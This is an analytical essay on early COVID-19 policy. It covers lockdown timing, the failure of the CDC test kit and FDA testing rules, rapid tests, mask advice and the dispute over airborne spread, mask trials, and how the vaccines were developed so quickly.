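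If Wood is right, the stay-at-home order deserves less credit than Hallett gives it, but acting a week earlier could still have mattered. Whatever made infections fall in March, whether advice, closures or fear, would have started from a smaller epidemic. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a separate model to move all the measures a week earlier and estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. It also found that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69, so acting earlier might have saved lives and restricted people's freedom less. This model also assumes that people would have responded in the same way a week sooner, before they had seen as many deaths.

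Other critics reject the whole approach. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of treating speculation as history. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a comparison in which countries that locked down earlier had no fewer excess deaths. Such comparisons have the same weakness as those between US states, where strict rules often followed bad outbreaks. The article makes a better point about Sweden. Imperial College's modellers had also predicted enormous losses there without a lockdown, but Swedes changed their behavior without an order and those losses never came.

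The exact number is therefore poorly supported, and a more careful estimate would be perhaps 10,000 to 30,000, if people had responded the same way. The conclusion that acting earlier would have helped is much better supported, because a growing epidemic is easier to stop when it is small, and the criticism does not challenge that.

### A stronger reaction than expected

Many people who saw the danger early were too pessimistic about how the pandemic would go. Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* collects examples from that spring. In March, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that governments could suppress the virus by copying a few features of China's policy, but within two months countries including New Zealand and Germany had done so. Scientists advising the British government expected the public to disobey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they predicted.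 Wei Dai, a well-known contributor to LessWrong, suggested on 1 March that 190 to 760 million people might die.

These forecasters failed to predict the late but forceful reaction, which Martin calls the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect. The name comes from a comic novel's Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to".

Later data weakened some of Martin's evidence. He admits that early data greatly overstated how many patients would need a hospital bed, so Dai's forecast failed partly because the disease was less severe than it looked. Martin replies that this cannot explain why forecasts of how many people would catch it were wrong. But Dai had assumed that half the world would catch the virus, and Bollyky and colleagues estimate that 43% had by September 2021, before Omicron. The strong reaction mostly postponed infections, though for many people until after a vaccine.

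Martin attributes the American R of about 1 to the same effect, in which rising infections frighten people into cutting risky contact and falling infections lead them to resume it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, R settles at 1 when people are frightened enough to cut risky contact by two-thirds. People react late, so R swings above and below 1 before it settles. Martin later noted such a swing in the American data.

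An R of 1 can still mean many deaths, because infections may hold steady at a hundred a day or a hundred thousand. If only a high death rate frightens the public into caution, the rate will stay high. Martin sees government planning as adding to this reaction, and thinks it can push R lower than fear alone would.

He also accepts that the effect has limits, and suggests it would have failed against a virus with an R of 8. Knock and colleagues put R at 2.8 before the restrictions and 0.68 during lockdown, a cut of about three-quarters. As a rough check, the same cut would bring an R of 8 down to about 2, and the epidemic would keep doubling.

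The best-known test of how much people changed their behavior by choice is *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson. They used phone location data to count visits to more than 2 million American businesses. To separate the effect of stay-at-home orders from the effect of fear, they compared similar businesses in the same local area across a state or county line, where only one side was under an order. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. People had begun staying away before the orders, stayed away more where more of their neighbors had died, and moved from crowded shops to quieter ones.

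This is good evidence for Martin's view, though it probably understates the effect of what governments did. An order in Illinois can frighten people in Iowa into staying home, and the comparison treats their caution as voluntary. Shop visits also don't measure infections. Orders may have mattered more for offices, schools and large gatherings, where one person's caution does little unless others are cautious too.

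One of Martin's commenters offers a less flattering reason for the strong reaction. Staying home protects the person who does it as well as everybody else, so nobody had to make a sacrifice for strangers or wait for others to go first. Buying masks for a national stockpile in 2017 brought no such personal benefit. Private fear also could not have replaced early government action, because most people became afraid when they saw deaths, which came three weeks after the infections that caused them.

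## Testing for the virus

A government that counts only deaths learns about its epidemic about three weeks late. Testing can cut the delay to roughly a week, the time it takes an infected person to fall ill, give a swab and get a result. A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test copies a chosen stretch of the virus's genetic code, roughly doubling the number of copies with each cycle of heating and cooling. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the stretch to copy, and a labelled piece called a probe gives off a signal when it binds to the copies.

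### The American kit

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, began developing a test kit in mid-January 2020. Its N1 and N2 components matched the new virus, and its N3 component matched a wider family of SARS-like coronaviruses. On 4 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted the kit emergency use authorization, which is permission to use a product in an emergency before full approval. CDC then shipped the kit to state and local public health laboratories.

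Each laboratory had to check the kit before using it on patients. Within days, many found that N3 gave a signal on samples containing no virus. N1 and N2 could detect the virus without it, but federal officials did not tell laboratories to leave N3 out until 26 February. CDC had a working replacement by the end of the month, about 24 days after the authorization. If infections were doubling every three days, they grew about 250-fold in that time.

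CDC investigators reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2021 that N3 had a design flaw. One end of its probe could stick to the end of a primer, and the two then copied each other and gave a signal without any virus. N1 had a smaller problem. Synthetic viral material had contaminated the ingredients while they were in a research laboratory for quality checks.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) looks at why nobody caught these faults. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees CDC and the FDA.) One laboratory, the Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Lab, developed most of the components, ran the quality control, and wrote the regulatory paperwork and the instructions. It had few resources and no set procedures for developing a test kit. As the emergency grew, CDC left a gap in oversight of the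 work. CDC had used a draft of its framework for scaling up a response since at least 2018 but did not finalize it until April 2022.

The inspector general says only that these weaknesses "may have contributed" to the failure, and credits CDC with producing a working kit within two months of seeing the genome. Accounts differ somewhat on whom to blame. NPR reported in November 2020 that a final quality check had suggested the kit could fail a third of the time, and that the laboratory released it anyway. BuzzFeed News, using internal documents and interviews, describes a small, underfunded laboratory at an agency whose laboratories Congress and several presidents had neglected for decades. Both accounts can be true, since an overstretched team is more likely to release a bad kit.

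### Who was allowed to test

The faulty kit needn't have stopped American testing, because many hospital and university laboratories could build a PCR test themselves. In normal times they could use one on patients without asking the FDA. The agency maintained that it had the authority to review tests that laboratories designed for their own use, but it rarely did so.

On 4 February the health secretary declared that the outbreak justified emergency authorizations for coronavirus tests. The declaration was meant to get tests into use faster, but it made this harder because the FDA now expected each laboratory to obtain an authorization before testing patients. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed his application and then learned that he also had to send a copy by post.

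On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. On 29 February the FDA announced that certified laboratories could start testing once they had checked their own tests, as long as they applied for authorization within 15 business days. The University of Washington was testing patients within days.

The Seattle Flu Study, a research project in the same city, had already tested for the virus without permission. It had been collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms, and Helen Chu, one of its leaders, spent weeks asking officials to let the team test the swabs for the coronavirus. They refused because the laboratory was not certified for clinical work and the participants had agreed only to flu research. The team tested the swabs anyway on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not recently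 travelled, which showed that the virus was spreading locally. Within a week, regulators told the team to stop.

The new rule would not have helped Chu, because it applied only to certified laboratories. The obstacles she met exist for good reasons, since an unreliable result can mislead a patient and people should have a say in what researchers do with their swabs. But somebody needed the authority to decide that finding out whether a pandemic had reached Seattle mattered more, and nobody used such authority in time.

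Yudkowsky's account of decision makers who do not gain from deciding well partly fits the FDA. An official who lets through a bad test can expect a scandal, while the harm from delaying a good one is spread among people who will never know about it. Still, the agency changed its rule within five days of a formal request. Five days was a long time that February, but this looks more like slowness than a stable equilibrium.

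### South Korea, Germany and the numbers

On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. The officials asked for tests and promised quick reviews. They authorized the first kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's kit, and a second on 12 February. South Korea's advantage over the United States was that it had several manufacturers working at once, so one faulty kit would not have stopped testing across the country.

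After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government created a fast way to authorize tests in an emergency.

A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin designed a PCR test that the WHO published in mid-January. German laboratories could use it, or a test of their own, without waiting for approval from a national agency. By the time Germany had a serious outbreak, laboratories across the country were testing.

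By 17 March, South Korea had tested about 290,000 people, or 5.6 per 1,000 residents. The US had run about 60,000 tests, or 0.2 per 1,000. The table shows testing levels five days later. The figures are approximate because some countries counted people and others counted samples, and Germany's total rose as late reports came in.

| Country | Tests by 22 March 2020 | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
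| South Korea | 332,000 | 6.4 |
| Germany | 480,000–600,000 | 6–7 |
| UK | 78,000 | 1.2 |
| US | 225,000 | 0.7 |

About 3% of South Korea's tests had come back positive, compared with 14% in the US. A high positive share usually means a country is testing only the most obvious cases and missing many others. By mid-April the US had caught up with South Korea in total tests per head, but by then its epidemic was so large that it needed more tests.

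At the start of March, the economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib (2020), cited slow American testing and low stocks of masks as evidence that governments are too cumbersome to protect people in a crisis. He expected them to do no better with an accidental nuclear war, an asteroid strike or "AI run amok". One of his readers rightly replied that South Korea has a government too. The comparison with South Korea is evidence against how the US organized testing in February 2020, but much weaker evidence about what governments in general can do.

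### What earlier testing could have achieved

The biggest potential benefit of testing was probably information. If testing reveals an epidemic two weeks before deaths do, and infections double every three days, leaders find out when it is about 25 times smaller. Until 27 February, the CDC's criteria mostly limited testing to people who had travelled from China or been near a known case, so the US was hardly looking for local spread, and a working test kit alone would not have changed that.

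Testing can also slow an epidemic directly, but only if people who test positive stay away from others. If testing finds a share *f* of infected people, and isolation prevents a share *s* of the infections they would have caused, the reproduction number falls from R to R × (1 − *fs*). Knock and colleagues estimated that R in England was 2.8 before restrictions. To bring that below 1, *fs* would have to exceed 64%, for example by finding 85% of infected people and preventing 80% of their onward infections.

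Britain fell far short of that. In surveys published in the *BMJ* in 2021, only 18% of British adults with symptoms said they had asked for a test, and about 43% said they had isolated fully. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, enough to lower R from 2.8 to 2.6. This calculation is crude because it ignores partial isolation and people traced before they fell ill. But when other precautions have lowered R to 1.2, *fs* only has to reach 17% to bring R below 1. Testing was therefore most useful alongside other measures, or very early, when tracers could still follow up every case.

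There is no good estimate of how many American lives a working kit would have saved. Germany's experience suggests caution about assuming the number is large. Germany tested early and had a much milder first wave than Britain, but its second wave was severe, and on the highest estimates its excess deaths over 2020 and 2021 came close to Britain's.

### The British system and the Module 7 report

Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but still ran short of tests. This is one of the main findings of Hallett's Module 7 report on testing, tracing and isolation, published on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, widespread community testing had stopped by March 2020, which the report attributes to a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity. Policymakers then had little data on how fast the virus was spreading, just as the epidemic took off. Even with a good test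 kit, the US would also have run short unless it had brought in its hospital and commercial laboratories.

The report also finds that people asked to isolate got too little money and practical help. In terms of the formula, Britain eventually spent heavily on raising *f* but neglected *s*. A worker without sick pay has a strong reason to avoid taking a test, or to go to work despite a positive result.

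Hallett makes nine recommendations, including a UK-wide system with reliable financial support for people who isolate. In De Souza (2026), *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, Britain's directors of public health welcome a single system but want local government to help design it. They also want data down to postcode level, because poor access to current data made it very hard to judge whether anything was working. A single system can share data and set common standards, but the American case suggests that if it relies on one supplier, a mistake by that supplier can stop all testing.

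Bereaved families in Wales are less satisfied. They told McNicholls Vale (2026), in *Covid group receive "most disappointing report to date"*, that the report sets out a chronology but holds nobody to account. Wales did not begin routine testing of care home residents and staff without symptoms until 16 May 2020, later than the rest of the UK. The Welsh government had said the scientific evidence was not yet strong enough. The families say the report points instead to a lack of resources and preparation. If so, the delay is harder to excuse under the ex ante standard, because weak evidence wasn't what held officials back.

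Coverage of the report calls the system costly, and the report's recommendations ask for a more cost-effective one. Lawyers for bereaved families went further during the hearings. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry* says that the government gave testing and tracing contracts to companies without enough experience, often at poor value. That is one side's argument, but in 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence that the English program, to which the government had allotted up to £37 billion over two years, had made a measurable difference to the epidemic.

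Much of the money went to tests rather than tracing. By late May 2021 the program had distributed 691 million rapid tests in England, but people had registered results for only 14% of them. The rest may have done some good, since people could test themselves and stay home without reporting the result. But nobody can show that this happened, and this is the gap in evaluation the public health directors complain of.

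### The argument over rapid tests

Rapid antigen tests detect the virus's proteins rather than its genetic code. They cost a few dollars and give a result in 15 to 30 minutes without a laboratory, but they need more virus in the sample than PCR does. Regulators and scientists disagreed for much of 2020 about how much this lower sensitivity mattered.

Rapid tests miss more infections than PCR does, but Michael Mina, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that this mattered little for controlling an epidemic. The amount of virus in the nose rises so fast that a rapid test usually turns positive within a day or so of PCR, while PCR can stay positive for weeks after a person has stopped being infectious. He reasoned that many of the infections rapid tests miss can no longer spread. Mina, Daniel Larremore and colleagues modelled regular screening and found that frequent testing and quick results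 mattered more than sensitivity, the share of infected people a test detects.

In a simplified example, people are infectious for six days and isolate as soon as they get a positive result. With a perfect PCR test once a week and results after two days, they spend about 19% of their infectious time in isolation. With a rapid test every three days, they spend about 58% of it in isolation, even if each test misses three in ten infectious people. The 58% figure assumes that the errors in repeated tests are independent, but a person who swabs badly may get a false negative every time.

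Critics such as the biostatistician Jon Deeks worried that people would test once and treat a negative result as permission to mix with others. In a mass testing pilot in Liverpool in November 2020, the rapid test found only 40% of the infections that PCR found among people without symptoms, but it found 10 of the 11 with the most virus. So a single rapid test is a poor way to clear somebody to visit a care home, but repeated tests can find many of the people most likely to infect others.

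The FDA judged rapid tests mainly by how well they agreed with PCR, and authorized them step by step:

| Date | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | First antigen test, which needs a special reader | |
| August 2020 | A $5 card test, for use by health workers | |
| November 2020 | | Mass testing pilot in Liverpool |
| December 2020 | First home test without a prescription, at about $30 | Authorization for self-testing at home |
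| March–April 2021 | Cheaper home tests without a prescription | Free tests twice a week for everyone in England |

American and British regulators even disagreed about the same test. In June 2021 the FDA told Americans to throw away the Innova test, which the English program relied on, because the maker had not backed up its claims about accuracy. British regulators reviewed the test again that month and let the program continue. The FDA was asking whether the maker had proved its claims, while the British regulators were asking whether the test was worth using for repeated screening.

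The first cheap American home tests arrived after the deadly winter of 2020–21, so the delay may have been harmful, though it is hard to say how harmful. England's experience suggests that many people given free tests would not have used them regularly, and those who tested positive would still have had to stay home for the tests to help.

### The case for caution

Regulators have a serious defence because bad tests also do harm. A false negative can send an infectious person back to work, and a false positive can put a healthy patient on a COVID-19 ward. The FDA later reviewed the first 125 requests from laboratories to authorize their own PCR tests and found problems with design or validation in 82. These problems did not necessarily mean wrong results for patients, and many laboratories fixed them.

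The FDA can also cite its experience with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, as evidence for requiring authorization. On 16 March 2020, under pressure to move faster, it let companies sell these tests without authorization if they had checked the tests themselves and told the agency. More than a hundred came onto the market within weeks, many of them inaccurate and some falsely advertised as FDA-approved. On 4 May the agency began requiring companies to apply for authorization. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in 2021 that the March policy had been flawed.

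Even a fairly good antibody test could mislead. Suppose that 5% of people have had the virus, and that a test detects 90% of them but also gives a false positive to 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would give 45 true positives and about 48 false ones, so more than half of those who tested positive would be wrong to think they had any protection.

This is good evidence against letting anyone sell a test unchecked, but weaker evidence for the February rule, which held back certified laboratories with trained staff who were answerable for their results. Delaying an antibody test by a month would also do little harm, unlike delaying a PCR test in February. South Korea's regulators checked their tests too, but arranged to do it quickly and with several manufacturers at once.

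The United States has still not settled who should check the tests that laboratories develop themselves. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to bring most of these tests under full regulation in stages, citing its pandemic experience as one reason. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, finding that Congress had never given the agency that power. The FDA may therefore find it harder to delay a university's test or stop a bad one in the next emergency.

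## Advice on masks and airborne spread

Almost anyone can make a cloth mask or open a window, whereas a PCR test needs a laboratory. In early 2020, American officials and WHO advised most people not to wear masks. WHO also denied that the virus was airborne, which is the kind of spread that opening windows reduces.

On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans in a tweet to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them (10News). Five weeks later, on 3 April, President Trump announced new CDC guidelines recommending face coverings (Tucker, Miller and Schneider, 2020, *Americans should cover faces when outside, CDC recommends*). WHO did not change its advice until 5 June, when it told governments to encourage masks where the virus was widespread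 and people could not easily keep apart (Medical Xpress, 2020, *Wear masks in public, says WHO in new coronavirus advice*).

### Why officials advised against masks

Adams said openly that one reason was to protect hospital supplies. Masks were scarce, and a nurse caring for infected patients needed one more than a shopper did. That justifies asking the public to leave medical masks to hospitals, even if masks work for everybody, but it doesn't apply to masks made at home from old T-shirts.

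WHO relied more on the weakness of the evidence. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) notes that WHO cited a lack of randomized trials in the community and feared that masks would create a false sense of security. Some American officials went further and suggested that masks could raise the risk of infection, according to CBS News' *Coronavirus Crisis*. The trial evidence was thin, so Adams could have known at most that nobody had shown that masks worked, but he tweeted that they did not work.

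WHO's theory of transmission also made masks look unnecessary for most people. Its guidance of 6 April 2020, *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, named the main routes as contact and respiratory droplets, which an infected person coughs or sneezes onto people within about a metre. If so, healthy people who keep their distance gain little from a mask. But cloth stops large droplets more easily than small ones, so the theory was a poor argument against masks on infected people. The advice made sense only if infected people had symptoms and so knew to cover up or stay home, which was hard to believe by April. Trump, quoted by AARP, attributed the CDC's reversal to studies showing that people without symptoms accounted for more of the spread than experts had thought.

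Many people later concluded that officials had lied about masks to protect the supply. It is more likely that officials who were worried about supplies stated a weakly supported belief with too much confidence. The best evidence for a lie is a June 2020 interview in which Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, attributed the early advice to the mask shortage. But in a private email on 5 February, which journalists obtained the following year, Fauci had told a former health secretary who was travelling that drugstore masks were not really effective at keeping out the virus. One traveller's mask made no difference to the national supply, so he probably believed what he said in public.

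The tweet still invited suspicion, because readers could not see why masks would protect nurses but not them. Adams left out the partial explanation that nurses have training, often wear close-fitting respirators and spend all day near infected patients.

### The error about particle size

Infection-control guidelines traditionally divided what people breathe out into droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and aerosols, which float. WHO and the CDC put the boundary at 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), which is far too low.

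In still air, a small particle falls at a speed of *v* = ρ*gd*²/18μ, where ρ is its density, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *d* is its diameter and μ is the viscosity of air. A watery particle 5 micrometres wide falls less than a millimetre a second and takes about half an hour to drop 1.5 metres. One 100 micrometres wide falls about 400 times as fast and lands in roughly five seconds. Rooms also have air currents of at least a few centimetres a second, which is easily enough to keep the smaller particle up for longer.

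By 1934, the engineer William Wells had worked out that droplets smaller than about 100 micrometres dry out and float, while larger ones land before they dry. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traces the 5-micrometre figure to research on which particles reach the deepest part of the lungs, which matters for tuberculosis. Later writers seem to have confused how deep a particle goes with how long it floats. Nobody recorded the mix-up, so this history is partly inference, but the physics doesn't depend on it.

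*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces another mistake to Charles Chapin, an American health officer whose 1910 book taught that most infections spread by close contact. Because people mostly infect those near them, his successors concluded that droplets were responsible. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out, like cigarette smoke. When researchers reduced crowding in American barracks during the Second World War and illness fell, they counted this as evidence for droplets, although less crowding would also have reduced infection from floating particles.

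Scientists who thought a disease was airborne had to meet a much higher standard of proof than those who thought it spread by droplets. Nobody had demanded an experiment like the one Wells and his colleagues ran on tuberculosis before classifying a disease as droplet-borne. The researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three a month caught the disease. None did in a second group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light.

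### How WHO changed its position

Scientists challenged the official view early. A March 2020 article in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that a cloud of warm, moist breath can carry droplets of all sizes for many metres. In April, a team led by the physicist Lidia Morawska presented evidence to WHO. The chemist Jose Jimenez wrote, in an account reposted by beSpacific, that WHO's experts were closed to the idea. In July, 239 scientists signed an open letter.

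| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne, and saying that it is counts as misinformation. |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible, but unlikely to matter much. |
| November 2020 | Ventilation helps, though WHO does not explain why it now thinks so. |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols are important, though WHO avoids the word "airborne". |
| December 2021 | One web page says that airborne spread matters at both short and long range. |
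| April 2024 | No single particle size separates droplets from aerosols. |

The CDC took a similar path. In September 2020 it posted a statement accepting airborne spread, took it down three days later, and acknowledged the importance of inhaled aerosols only on 7 May 2021.

WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air* (2024) replaces "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles" of any size, and distinguishes between breathing them in and having them land on the eyes, nose or mouth. Four other public health agencies endorsed the report, but WHO said it would need more research before changing any guidance on preventing infection.

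WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, conceded that the delay was unjustified even by what was known at the time. As she left the job, she said that WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier "based on the available evidence", The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error it made at start of Covid outbreak* reports.

Jimenez and colleagues suggest that cost may have contributed to the reluctance to accept airborne spread, since doing so meant buying better respirators for health workers and improving ventilation. Randall and colleagues add that WHO's infection-control committee had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne disease. Morawska, Jimenez and others who wrote these histories are not neutral, because they also led the challenge to WHO's position. Still, the committee's membership is easy to check, and the lack of a physicist would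 have made it less likely to notice an error in physics.

Earlier acceptance of airborne spread would have favored outdoor gatherings, ventilation and better-fitting masks over scrubbing surfaces and putting up plastic screens. There is no good estimate of how many infections this would have prevented. But nearly ten months passed between the scientists' letter and WHO's statement of April 2021, a period that included the first pandemic winter in Europe and North America.

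### What the mask trials found

The largest trial was in rural Bangladesh, where Abaluck and colleagues paired 600 villages and randomly chose one from each pair for a campaign of free masks, reminders in markets and mosques, and encouragement from local leaders. Over eight weeks, 42% of people in the campaign villages wore masks properly, compared with 13% in the others. The share of people with both symptoms and antibodies to the virus was 0.68% with the campaign and 0.76% without it, a relative reduction of about 9%.

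Two-thirds of the campaign villages received surgical masks and the rest received cloth ones. The table shows the change in symptomatic infections compared with the paired villages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Age | Surgical masks | Cloth masks |
|---|---|---|
| All | −11% (−22 to 0) | −6% (−22 to +10) |
| Under 40 | −3% (−17 to +10) | +6% (−13 to +25) |
| 40–49 | +1% (−18 to +20) | −29% (−54 to −3) |
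| 50–59 | −23% (−41 to −5) | −16% (−48 to +15) |
| 60 and over | −35% (−55 to −16) | +8% (−23 to +40) |

The result for surgical masks in older people is the most encouraging, because older people were the most likely to die. But the cloth mask results vary between age groups in a way that looks like chance, which is a reason to be cautious about the surgical mask results too. Only about 40% of people with symptoms agreed to a blood test. When Abaluck and colleagues filled in the missing results with averages, the reduction for people over 60 with surgical masks shrank to 30%.

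A more serious criticism is that staff enrolled more people in the campaign villages, as Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht found when they reanalysed the data in 2022. Roughly 175,000 people there reported on their symptoms, compared with 161,000 in the other villages. The number who reported COVID-like illness was only 4% lower in the campaign villages (13,307 against 13,853), while the rate was nearly 12% lower. If the extra people were healthier than average, the difference in rates overstates how much masks helped.

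The trial is better evidence against WHO's worry that masks would give people a false sense of security. People in the campaign villages kept their distance from others slightly more often than people in the control villages, so any reduction in illness may be partly due to distancing rather than masks.

In the spring of 2020, researchers in the Danish trial recruited 6,024 adults and advised about half of them to wear surgical masks outside the home. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* reports 18% lower odds of infection in the mask group, with a range from 46% lower to 23% higher. Fewer than half of that group wore masks as advised. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, and it measured only whether masks protect the wearer, not other people.

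In January 2023 Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023). The review pooled trials of masks, most of them from before the pandemic. Groups that received masks had an estimated 5% less flu-like or COVID-like illness than groups that did not, with a confidence interval from 16% less to 9% more. They had an estimated 1% more laboratory-confirmed infections, with a confidence interval from 28% less to 42% more. The reviewers wrote that masks in the community "probably" made little or no difference, but that their effects were uncertain.

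Tom Jefferson, the lead author, then told an interviewer that there was no evidence that masks made any difference. In *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023), Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the claim that masks don't work "inaccurate and misleading" and described the review's results as inconclusive. Sensible Medicine's *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco* accuses her of giving in to pressure from a newspaper columnist. Cochrane wanted to reword the review's summary, but dropped the plan in June 2024 after talks with the reviewers.

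Soares-Weiser's reading fits the numbers better, because a range that includes 28% fewer infections is consistent with a useful benefit. But sceptics can fairly say that the pooled trials did not show one.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing the effect of wearing a mask with the effect of advising people to wear one. If wearing a mask cuts a person's risk by a share *e*, a campaign that raises mask-wearing from 13% to 42% multiplies infections by (1 − 0.42*e*)/(1 − 0.13*e*). If masks halve the risk, infections fall by only about 15%. If masks cut it by a fifth, infections fall by 6%, which most trials are too small to detect. The 9% reduction in Bangladesh implies that masks cut risk by about 30%, though this ignores any protection masks give to people who aren't wearing them.

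A mask that filters better doesn't necessarily prevent more infections either. N95 respirators use electrically charged fibres to catch small particles, and they seal closely around the face. But Jefferson and colleagues found no clear difference in laboratory-confirmed influenza between people wearing N95s and people wearing surgical masks, perhaps because health workers took their masks off during breaks or caught the virus at home.

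### What an adviser could have said in March 2020

Advisers could have given good advice without waiting for these trials. They could have asked the public to leave medical masks to hospitals, and said that a homemade mask might protect other people, though nobody knew by how much, and was no substitute for keeping a distance. The CDC recommended cloth masks in April, but people could have made them just as cheaply in February.

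Other places had already found ways to combine public masking with a limited supply. Taiwan began rationing masks in early February. The Czech government required people to cover their faces from 19 March, and many sewed their own masks. Masks were not enough to prevent outbreaks in Hong Kong, which had several epidemics even though almost everyone there wore one from January 2020. *Face masks and COVID-19* notes that most of the city's large clusters began in places where people did not wear masks, such as restaurants, gyms and dormitories.

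Even a small reduction in transmission would have been valuable while cases were growing exponentially. If masks cut R by 10%, the sixth round of infection, about a month later, would have 47% fewer new infections than it would without masks. An adviser who saw only a one-in-four chance of this effect should still have recommended cloth masks, because they cost so little.

Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, objects that this is a double standard. He argues that scientists rightly refused to recommend the drug hydroxychloroquine before trials, which found that it did harm. But a drug can injure the person who takes it, whereas wearing a cloth mask in a shop is likely to do little harm, and people can take the mask off. His objection is stronger against long-lasting mandates, particularly for young children, because the harms were greater and governments had time to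 run trials.

### Trust and changing advice

It is hard to say how much the reversal damaged trust, because so much else happened in the same months. The reversal did not stop most Americans from following the new advice. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time rose from 65% in June 2020 to 85% in August.

Studies of changing advice in general give more reason for concern. In a survey of 4,208 American adults in February 2022, published in *Health Affairs*, people with little trust in public health agencies mainly blamed political influence and inconsistent recommendations, though some may have been justifying a distrust they already felt. In 2020 experiments on reactions to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down uncertainty could win support at first, but a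 later reversal could weaken that support or reduce trust in science. If mask advice works the same way, Adams's certainty did more harm than the CDC's change in advice.

The main defence of the reversal is that advisers should change their advice when the evidence changes. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm makes this case in Stanford Medicine's *Michael Osterholm on Pandemic Threats, Public Trust, and the Future of Vaccines* (2026). He compares advisers to weather forecasters, who can change a forecast even if the earlier one wasn't wrong, but who need to explain why. This is a fair defence of the CDC's decision in April 2020, because evidence of spread by people without symptoms had grown.

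It is a much weaker defence of WHO's statement that the virus was not airborne. Osterholm himself says in the same interview that American government scientists already understood airborne spread and how well N95s work. WHO and the CDC also failed to explain their later changes properly. Jimenez and colleagues note that neither highlighted them in press conferences or major campaigns, so people who had learned the old advice could easily have missed the correction.

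## Vaccine development and Operation Warp Speed

WHO took more than a year to acknowledge that airborne spread was important. In less time, scientists designed several vaccines, tested them on tens of thousands of people and began giving them to the public.

### From genome to vaccination

The first dose outside a trial came 332 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
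|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the genome. |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design. |
| 16 March | A volunteer in Seattle receives the first trial dose of Moderna's vaccine. |
| 23 April | BioNTech in Germany and Oxford University in Britain begin trials in people. |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer, BioNTech's American partner, each begin a trial planned for about 30,000 people. |
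| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine is more than 90% effective. |
| 2 December | Britain authorizes the Pfizer vaccine. |
| 8 December | Margaret Keenan, aged 90, receives the first dose of Britain's vaccination program. |
| 11 and 18 December | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. |

Developing a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. The mumps vaccine, the usual example of a fast one, took about four years in the 1960s. Scientists have been trying to make an HIV vaccine for about four decades without success, so in January 2020 nobody could be sure that a coronavirus vaccine was possible.

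Designing the vaccines took very little of the 11 months. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, designed its vaccine within two days. The rest of the time went to testing the vaccines, manufacturing them and getting them authorized by regulators.

### Why it took months

Scientists had done much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines before the pandemic. The virus uses its spike protein to enter cells. The protein changes shape in the process, and the most useful antibodies recognize the original shape. By 2017, researchers working on MERS had found that they could hold the spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids with stiffer ones. Moderna, Pfizer and several other companies used the same technique in 2020.

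The Moderna and Pfizer vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that cells read as instructions for making a protein. The vaccines carry the instructions for the coronavirus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to attack. In 2005 the biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it caused much less inflammation. A company can adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus mostly by changing the mRNA sequence. Hallett notes that many earlier mRNA vaccines were meant for cancer, so part of the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development came from research with a different purpose.

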